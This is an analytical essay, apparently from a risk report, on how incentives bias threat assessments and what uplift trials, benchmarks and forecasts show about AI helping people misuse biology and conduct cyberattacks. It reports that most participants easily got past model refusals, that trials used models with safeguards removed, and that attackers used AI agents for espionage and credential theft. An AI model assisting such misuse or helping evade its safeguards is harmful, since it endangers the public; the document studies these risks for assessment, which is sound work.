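Bioterrorism assessors can study an attack's possible effects much more easily than its possible perpetrators. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained in 2008 that risk assessments had concentrated on vulnerabilities and worst cases and paid little attention to what real adversaries wanted or could do. It cited the CDC's 1999 list of potential biological weapons as an early example, but accepted that the approach was partly unavoidable because intelligence was so scarce. Leaving out the attacker's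 intentions and failures makes a threat look larger. Omissions can also lower an estimate, as when the IPCC left ice-sheet flow out of its estimates of sea-level rise.

Secrecy can narrow an assessment further. During a dispute over whether to publish experiments on H5N1 bird flu, a board of scientific advisers controlled access to the papers. Intelligence analysts, whose job included judging who might misuse the work, could not see them and joined the discussion only after the board had made its first recommendations, according to The World's *Publishing data on new disease strains draws concern of intelligence analysts* (2016). The board's analysis focused on technical questions. *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, Georgia Tech's announcement of a talk by Kathleen Vogel, describes a wider pattern in which the organisation of laboratories and agencies had shaped American assessments of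 biological weapons since the 1990s.

### Too low before, too high afterwards?

These pressures may push estimates down before a government acknowledges a hazard and up afterwards. An official who raises the alarm early risks ridicule and angers an industry. Once the government has acknowledged the hazard, officials are blamed for what they missed. In the invented example, if overstating is penalised nine times as heavily as understating, the best figure to announce is about 150 deaths. If the penalties are reversed, it is 6,800, a 47-fold rise without any new information about the hazard.

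| Hazard | Before acknowledgement | Afterwards | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSE and vCJD | Too low | Early warnings far too high, central estimates good from 2001 | Yes |
| Iraq's weapons | Too low in 1990 | Too high in 2002 | Yes, after a delay |
| AIDS in the United States | Too low in 1981 | Somewhat too high | Yes |
| AIDS worldwide | Too low in Africa | Far too high in 1987, then slightly too low | Partly |
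| Pandemic influenza, 2009 | Too high | Too high, but falling | Only afterwards |
| COVID-19 deaths | – | Too low in spring 2020 | No |
| Sea-level rise | – | Too high in 1990, too low in 2001 | No |

BSE best fits the idea that a change in incentives can abruptly raise an estimate. Newby and Thomas describe a sudden switch in 1996, when a government that had implied beef was absolutely safe began to spend about a hundred times as much on precautions. They think ministers had never learned to explain a small but acceptable risk. After implying that there was no danger, the government could not easily say that the danger was slight. But the first ten patients were also evidence, and any honest forecaster would have raised the estimate because of them. We can't tell from the published record how much of the jump came from the evidence and how much from the change in incentives.

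American analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and overestimated it in 2002. The shock of discovering the first error may have helped cause the second, but something else probably contributed, because six years after the war analysts still reported "no firm evidence" that Iraq had restarted the programme.

The first half of the pattern, underestimation before acknowledgement, is also close to automatic. If officials ignored a hazard and later had to acknowledge it, they had almost by definition underestimated it, and the table leaves out the hazards they were right to ignore. Whether overestimation follows acknowledgement is a fairer test, and the record on that is mixed. Warnings were too high for vCJD, influenza, Iraq and American AIDS cases, but too low for COVID-19 deaths and, later, for HIV worldwide and sea level. Overestimation can follow an embarrassing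 failure, but not reliably enough to show which way to adjust a new estimate.

### The incentives of AI assessors

AI developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, and critics accuse them both of exaggerating the results and of hiding them. Critics who allege exaggeration say that a company makes its product sound powerful by calling it dangerous, and may gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the developer Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that favoured it. Sacks also had an interest, since he spoke for an administration that wanted fewer rules for AI.

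The opposite charge is that companies would rather not find a dangerous result, because it means delays and expensive safeguards. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed what eight developers had published. It found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk at all. OpenAI reported four such tests for its o3 and o4-mini models, in a section that appeared much shorter than those for some earlier models. Anthropic reported ten for Claude Opus 4 but did not publish its scoring scheme or the reasons for its danger thresholds, so outsiders had to take much on trust. Some of this secrecy may keep useful details from attackers, but Ho and Berg doubted that this explained every omission.

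Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 is an open case of asymmetric loss. In May 2025 the company switched on stronger protections, designed for models at the level of danger it calls ASL-3, which could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use biological and similar weapons. It did not say that the model had this ability. It called the step precautionary and said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". The company was asking for evidence of absence, as the analysts of Iraq had, but it said so and used the standard to choose safeguards rather than to assert a fact. Ho and Berg thought the decision largely justified, although they did not find strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Reading the new protections as a finding that the model was that dangerous would repeat the mistake of people who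 thought the British government expected 65,000 influenza deaths.

The published results can therefore be biased in both directions at once. A company that runs ten tests has more chances of getting an alarming score than one that runs four, and people are likely to repeat the most alarming score. A company that runs no tests has nothing to report, which readers may mistake for safety. Both effects can occur without anyone being dishonest, and we can't infer from them whether the models are more or less dangerous than people think.

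Ho and Berg suggest that readers might place more trust in outside evaluators, such as the British and American governments' testing institutes, RAND and SecureBio. These organisations don't sell the models, but they have their own incentives. They often need a developer's permission to test a model before release, so they have a reason not to offend the developer. Those that exist to reduce catastrophic risks would also find it harder to raise money if the risks turned out to be small. The SecureBio researchers who argued in October 2026 that inexperience is a weak barrier to biological misuse work for an organisation with that mission. But their figures on biology graduates are public, so critics can check the argument without determining the researchers' motives.

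Funders add a selection effect. If a foundation compares many possible catastrophes and funds work on the one with the highest estimate, it should expect that estimate to be too high, for the reason Smith and Winkler describe. The researchers it hires will probably have already found the threat convincing, as some experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament probably did. AI companies could select for the opposite view by funding experts who think the technology is safe enough to sell.

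Governments face pressure both to lower their estimates and to raise them, sometimes within a single department. In 2025 the American testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belonged to the Department of Commerce, whose job is to help American business. The British agriculture ministry was in a similar position during the BSE crisis, when it was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety. Defence and intelligence agencies are more likely to suffer for missing an attack than for predicting one that never comes, which probably pushes their estimates up rather than down. If a serious AI-assisted attack occurred, the security agencies would probably gain influence within days, and official estimates would probably rise by more than the attack justified.

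## Controlled studies of how much AI helps people misuse biology

AI developers, outside evaluators and governments all have reasons to overstate or understate the risk of AI helping people make biological weapons, so experiments that anyone can check are useful. In the largest laboratory trial, AI models from mid-2025 gave beginners little or no measurable advantage over using the internet, but similar models more than tripled beginners' accuracy on written questions. Much of this difference comes from what the researchers measured, and neither result is strong evidence about the more capable models of late 2026.

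### Benchmarks and uplift studies

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, one of the best known in this field, measures how well a model can troubleshoot virus experiments. Many of its questions include images, and the writers tried to choose problems whose answers are not on the internet. Ho and Berg report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. That score is low partly because each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true one and no false ones. Someone guessing at random would get a question with four statements right one time in 16.

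In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists on this test. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to *RSP Evaluations* (2026), a set of third-party notes on one of Anthropic's system cards (developers' reports on their tests of a model).

Ho and Berg argue that low scores on such benchmarks are more informative than high ones, because a model that can't answer the questions probably adds little risk, while one that can may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. But they rate the Virology Capabilities Test well above the other common benchmarks because it aims to test practical knowledge. They thought many questions in one older benchmark resembled a science quiz.

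An uplift study scores people instead of models. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group with AI or a group with only the internet, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI. Anthropic's reason for using the internet as the comparison is that it is the easiest alternative to access.

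Researchers express uplift in several ways, which can make the same result look larger or smaller. Suppose 10 of 100 internet users and 15 of 100 AI users complete a task. The difference is five percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. The odds ratio compares successes with failures in each group:

(15 ÷ 85) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) ≈ 1.6

The ratio of success rates and the odds ratio are nearly the same when success is rare, but they differ a lot when it is common. A rise from 50% to 75% has a ratio of 1.5 but an odds ratio of 3.

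### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025 the research non-profit Active Site ran the largest and longest laboratory trial of this kind so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Those with AI could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

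The participants attempted five tasks with low-risk materials. Three "core" tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study's main measure was how many people completed all three.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
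| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. The result surprised most of the experts who had tried to predict it.

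The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no effect. If AI made no difference and each task were a coin toss, the AI group would still do better on at least four of the five 19% of the time. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons largely repeat one another and are weaker evidence than they sound.

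The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI completed this task, compared with 62% of those without it (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks. If AI had no real effect, four independent tests would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one result that strong.

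After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. For an average beginner using mid-2025 models, a modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a tripling is unlikely.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. But the funders had little room to influence the result, because Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began and the scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

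### What the trial could have missed

A trial can miss a real effect because it has too few participants or too few successes. Its power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The tasks proved much harder than their pilot tests had suggested.

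The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13, or 17%, for a statistically significant result. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the AI group's true success rate was roughly 22%, more than three times the internet group's. Hong and colleagues estimated somewhat higher chances of detection, at 73% for a tripling of the odds, which corresponds to a success rate of about 17%, but only 36% for a doubling. The trial could therefore easily have missed an effect that would matter a great deal for security.

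The participants may also have got less out of the models than more practised users would. This is called under-elicitation, when a test fails to show the full ability of a model or of a person using it. Everyone had four hours of AI training, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

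If under-elicitation held people back, we might expect heavier users to do better. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at cell culture, which they interpreted as evidence against a simple relationship. But the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with a substantial benefit from heavier use. How much someone types is also a poor measure of skill, because people who are stuck may ask the most questions.

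### Bad advice or lack of skill?

If the beginners failed because they lacked the tacit knowledge that laboratory work requires, newer, better models might not help them much. But such models could help a great deal if the beginners failed because the models they used gave them bad advice.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis that supports the second explanation for at least one task, molecular cloning. They read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for that task. Before doing any hands-on work, participants had to make two choices on paper, and an AI model could in principle have made both correctly for them.

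In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had also requested several wrong materials and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that only 29 people had made both choices correctly in their final attempt, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

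The true rate for an ordinary beginner may be lower than 41%, because people who recognize bad advice are probably also more capable in the lab. The 41% figure doesn't measure uplift, which would require comparing it with the equivalent figure for the internet group. In that group, 14 of 76 people completed the task without any AI.

We can roughly estimate the effect of the bad advice by assuming that correct advice would have led all 60 people to make the right choices, and that 41% of them would then have succeeded. About 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. Even on these generous assumptions, correcting the advice at this stage would have raised the ratio only to about 1.75. This estimate leaves out any help that better models might give with the later stages.

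Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in earlier models, and handle badly written questions better. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. However, they assessed the quality of the models' advice and did not test whether beginners do better in the lab with newer models.

Other recent tests suggest that the problem of bad advice has shrunk but not disappeared. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found that leading models still do not reliably produce a complete and workable plan for this kind of task. The faulty plans usually look complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knows the work can see the mistakes. This finding is compatible with the reanalysis, because a model can get the two choices right and still make an error elsewhere in the plan.

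Benchmarks can also underestimate models. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, and all three real runs worked, a higher success rate than in simulation. This was probably because the people running the real test showed the model its error messages until it had fixed the errors. Three runs of one task are very little evidence, but robots matter to the argument about tacit knowledge because they replace some of the handwork that beginners fail at.

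Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts its cost at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used biology benchmark. Staff and time were greater obstacles than money, since the trial took four people more than a year, and companies launched four leading models while it was running.

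### Much larger gains on written tasks

AI made a far bigger difference in a study without laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI, tested 57 beginners on written and computer-based problems from eight benchmarks. Ten people without a science background answered many questions each, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and most of them did one longer task. The models were of the same generation as those Active Site used.

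Zhang and colleagues write that beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. After adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5. That is still well above the 1.42 estimated for a typical task in the Active Site trial, and above the top of that estimate's interval.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Beginners with AI also beat the experts on two of the three other tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study is also not evidence that the beginners could do an expert's job, because they did not have to carry out any of the work they described.

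AI gave no advantage on one of the eight benchmarks, a long virology task. The internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the need to search for information, which is where AI would have helped most. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to answer, so this result is less reliable than the others.

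The study probably overstates how much AI helps with laboratory work, because it leaves out all hands-on work. It probably understates what the models could do on paper, since the best model working alone outscored the AI-assisted beginners on most of the tests, including one on molecular biology (49% to 25%). The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of difficult questions, on which assisted beginners scored 28% and the best model 21%. People who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

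AI also made people more confident in their answers. When participants said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. Someone planning an attack who relied on AI advice would be badly overconfident, though less so than someone who relied on the internet.

### The Los Alamos pilot

The only other laboratory trial covered here is a small study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to carry out a common three-day procedure. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1, a model released in 2024, and five used the internet alone.

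Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who didn't have AI. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. Romero-Severson and colleagues report three for the internet group, but the successes they describe across the two attempts add up to two.

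The researchers offered help to anyone who got stuck. This probably reduced the measured benefit of AI, because the people without AI needed an expert more. In early sessions, another version of ChatGPT repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded mainly that uplift can be measured in a real laboratory, and a trial of ten people can't support much more than that.

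### Developers' own trials

Two studies from early 2024 are now mostly of historical interest because they tested written plans and used models far less capable than current ones. RAND researchers asked teams to plan a biological attack and found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with and without AI. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of a group of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and found small improvements that were also not statistically significant.

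Anthropic has since run similar trials on newer models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, which had run its 2024 study on an earlier model.

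The published results of Anthropic's trial are hard to interpret. Ho and Berg point out that the internet group for Claude Opus 4 scored 25%, and that Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score. The threshold would therefore be 125%, which is impossible to reach if the scale ended at 100%, and Anthropic did not say whether the scale ended there.

In 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported two trials with trained biologists. In the first, participants wrote plans for a demanding virology task. Those who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to *RSP Evaluations*. Nobody in either group produced a complete plan. In the second, participants planned a biological catastrophe. *CB Threat Models* reports that graders judged no plan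 to be both credible and much improved by the model.

These trials are important because trained biologists may be more dangerous users of AI than beginners. The fall from 6.6 to 4.3 errors suggests that newer models give experts better help, but it is a comparison between models, not between AI and the internet. It is also unclear how much a fall in errors reduces safety, since a plan with four critical errors could fail just as surely as one with seven. The trials probably overestimate what participants could achieve in practice, because participants only had to write a plan. But they had a few days and no real stake in the outcome, so they may have done worse than a determined expert would.

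OpenAI's most recent evidence includes tests of a model working without a human partner. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have a threshold for how much uplift would be concerning. In a separate exercise, two experts tried to get new ideas for biological threats out of the model and found that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" creatively. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-stocked laboratory, which probably makes the model look more useful to an attacker than it would be, but it also left out anything a capable human partner could add.

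### Which way the studies err

The table sorts the main weaknesses of these studies by the direction in which each probably moves an estimate of the danger.

| Weakness | Probable effect on the estimate | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No physical work | Too high | Benchmarks, written tasks, developers' trials |
| Equipment and materials supplied | Too high | Both laboratory trials |
| Safeguards switched off | Too high for ordinary access | Active Site, Anthropic in 2025 |
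| Users unskilled with AI | Too low | Active Site, Zhang and colleagues |
| Models refuse to answer | Too low for what the models can do | Zhang and colleagues |
| Older models | Too low for 2026 | Both laboratory trials, Zhang and colleagues |
| Little time | Probably too low | All the trials |
| No trained biologists | Too low for experts | Both laboratory trials, Zhang and colleagues |

Supplying an ideal laboratory raises the success rate of people with and without AI, so it may not change the ratio between the two rates. Suppose 12% of people with AI and 8% without it succeed in a supplied laboratory, but only a quarter of those who succeed could have set one up themselves. Without the supplied laboratory, the rates would fall to 3% and 2%. The ratio would still be 1.5, but the difference, which determines how many extra people could do harm, would fall from four percentage points to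 one. The ratio would rise if AI also helped people to set up a laboratory, as it might. If AI multiplied the chance of passing each of three successive stages by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of passing all three by 2.9. A trial that covers only some of the stages can therefore exaggerate how many people would succeed and still understate how much AI multiplies their chance of success.

Results from short trials are similarly ambiguous. The Active Site participants had 156 hours, while a real attacker could take years, so Ho and Berg warn that such studies may underestimate uplift. More time would almost certainly have raised the success rate in both groups, but it might not have widened the gap between them. If AI mainly makes people faster, as it did in cell culture, the internet group could eventually catch up.

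A study of what a model can do should remove refusals, because a refusal hides knowledge that someone else might extract, but a study of what the public can do should leave them in. Refusals seem to have been a weak obstacle in 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, although people may not mention every refusal they meet. Refusals also change over time, so two studies of the same model could get different results just because they ran in different months. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered about 37% of a set of harmless biology questions in October 2026 and 57% in early November.

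The lack of trained biologists in the laboratory trials may be the most serious gap. Experts can catch a model's mistakes and use the rest of its advice, while beginners often can't tell good advice from bad. Experts also need less help, so AI might multiply their chance of success by a smaller factor and still enable more attacks. If AI raised a beginner's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, it would triple that chance but add only 0.2 percentage points. If it raised an expert's chance from 20% to 30%, it would multiply that chance by only 1.5 but add 10 percentage points, 50 times as much. There are many more beginners than experts, so the total danger also depends on how many people in each group would attempt an attack, which no uplift study measures.

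## Forecasts of AI misuse compared with results so far

Assessors have to forecast how often people will misuse AI and how much harm they will do, because uplift trials can't show either. Some of these forecasts can now be checked against results. Biology experts expected AI to match leading virologists years later than it did, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. British officials correctly forecast a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, while warnings about AI in the 2024 elections seem to have been overstated for that year. Nobody can yet score the forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics.

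### When AI would match a team of virologists

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028. Participants gave one estimate without conditions and others that assumed AI had reached a particular level of ability by early 2026.

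| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with stronger safeguards on AI and compulsory screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

The median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, more than five years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median estimate of the remaining time was therefore probably about ten times too long. AI had probably also reached a second threshold, for answering long questions about biological threats.

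Part of this error was about what the models could already do. The institute compared o3 with teams of virologists only after it had surveyed the forecasters, so the forecasters had to guess how far the models were behind the virologists. But participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made the same kind of mistake about mathematics, even though the models' earlier scores were public.

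The error matters because the experts had tied a fivefold increase in risk to this test. Let p be the chance that AI would pass it by early 2026, and r the risk of an epidemic if it didn't. Someone who holds both of the first two estimates in the table must believe that

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Even if r were zero, p could be at most 20%. Once AI passed the test, that person should have raised the estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%. The two medians may come from different people, so this only roughly indicates what the group should have concluded.

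### How much AI would help beginners

Forecasters in the institute's next survey erred in the opposite direction. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 forecasters' predictions of the main result of the Active Site trial, in which beginners attempted three core laboratory tasks with or without AI.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI | Ratio |
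|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.00 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

The overall median forecast was about five times the actual success rate for the AI group (+0.72 on the log scale) and nearly twice the actual rate for the internet group (+0.26). Chance could explain the smaller miss. If the true success rate had been 12%, a group of 76 would have had five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. But if the true rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been only 0.4%.

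The forecasters were therefore clearly wrong about how many beginners would succeed with AI, but less clearly wrong about how much AI helps. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial's 95% interval still includes the ratio of 2.25 implied by their forecasts.

The virologists forecast success rates least accurately, but their two medians imply the smallest relative benefit from AI. Their main mistake seems to have been misjudging beginners, possibly because people who have done laboratory work for years may forget how hard it was to learn.

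The differences between the groups of forecasters could be partly chance. In tests comparing their average forecasts, the lowest P value was 0.065, for virologists against everyone else when forecasting the AI group's results. For superforecasters against all the experts, the P values were 0.239 for forecasts of the AI group and 0.727 for forecasts of the group without AI. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in just over three-quarters of the samples.

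A ranking of individuals gives somewhat stronger evidence. The 15 most accurate forecasters, judged on 12 questions, were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If the groups were equally skilled, the chance of no virologist ranking in the top 15 would be only about 1.5%. However, Parry and colleagues chose the cut-off of 15 arbitrarily. All the questions also concerned one trial, so the result doesn't show that virologists would be worse at forecasting an epidemic.

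Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result and saw one another's predictions. They then gave new estimates of the chance that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the most accurate forecasters it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

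Such a small change can be reasonable, because a trial of 2025 models is limited evidence about 2028 and an outbreak depends on much more than whether beginners can do laboratory work. But the forecasters' other answers suggest that they should have started with a higher estimate. When they imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models, their median estimate of the risk was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. They had expected 27% to succeed with the 2025 models, which implies a risk of about 0.7% or more, but they had put it at 0.3%. Medians from separate questions need not be exactly consistent, but many respondents had probably not connected their answers, as Williams had suspected of some participants in the earlier tournament.

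Their starting estimate is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 study. The trial's organisers first approached the institute in August 2025, after AI had passed the virology test. Experts in the earlier study had put the risk at 1.5% if AI passed that test. The later forecasters gave 0.3%, even though their broader definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups were different people, so we can't tell whether anyone changed their mind, but the gap does suggest that conditional forecasts are a poor guide to what experts will say once the condition is met.

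After seeing the result, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Half of them gave figures between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. They agreed closely even though four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The later reanalysis attributed some of the failures to bad advice from the models, which is a reason to expect a success rate above 7% with newer models. If a repeat of the trial shows that the forecast was too low, the forecasters will have overcorrected, as American intelligence analysts did after they underestimated Iraq.

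### Cyberattacks

Forecasts of cyberattacks can be compared with what attackers have done. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, published an assessment of the next two years, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It published a second, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. Both use British intelligence analysts' official probability scale, on which "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "unlikely" means 25–35%.

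| NCSC forecast | Stated likelihood | Record so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the number and impact of attacks by January 2026 | Almost certain | Officials reported an increase but gave no figures | Probably right |
| More advanced uses of AI appear before 2025 | Unlikely | First reported AI-run espionage campaign detected in September 2025 | Right, as far as is known |
| AI tools reach more kinds of attackers by 2027 | Highly likely | States, criminals and activists used them by August 2026 | Right |
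| AI improves existing methods instead of creating new ones, to 2027 | Highly likely | Attackers mostly exploit known weaknesses | Right so far |
| Fully automated advanced attacks appear by 2027 | Unlikely | AI does most of the work in some attacks, but people choose the targets | Open |

The forecast of more attacks was the least likely of these to be wrong, because it didn't say how large the increase would be. In its annual review in late 2024, NCSC (2024) said criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. But the agency was in effect assessing its own forecast, and nobody else can check that assessment without a count of attacks.

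More specific warnings came in 2026. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence, and said "The timeline is not years, it is months". In September *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued security fixes at a record rate since the warning, but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. At that point the June warning could have looked like a false alarm. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Experts had still not seen attackers exploit software flaws at anything like the rate companies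 were finding them.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes attackers who combine cheap models with software that security testers built to probe their clients' systems. The two November statements may be compatible, because a marked rise from a low starting point can still be small compared with the surge in newly discovered flaws. If the rise continues, the June warning will have been right about direction and timing.

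The size of the rise is unknown. The NCSC depends partly on organisations reporting incidents, and these attacks are easy to notice because the software tries so many things at once. Quieter attackers who use AI may go uncounted. But companies now look for AI in every attack, so some of the increase may come from recognising its use more often.

The agency also judged that organisations could prevent nearly everything it had seen by following standard advice. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses were new. The tools gave typical attackers no new abilities, but made their work faster, cheaper and more thorough. The NCSC had forecast this pattern in both assessments.

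The agency was less accurate about how soon AI would work on its own. In May 2025 it thought skilled people would have to stay involved in advanced attacks until 2027. Four months later, in mid-September, Anthropic detected a campaign in which attackers used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases (Fortune, 2025). *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic had expected such abilities to develop, but its researchers wrote that what stood out was "how quickly they have done so at scale" (Dallas Express).

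The method then spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, found it among every type of attacker investigated, from state agencies to individuals. In one case, criminals who had broken into a software company collected login credentials for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Johnson quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike on another attack, in which someone directed an AI agent at a healthcare organisation in Argentina with only rudimentary instructions. The agent found a way in within 90 minutes.

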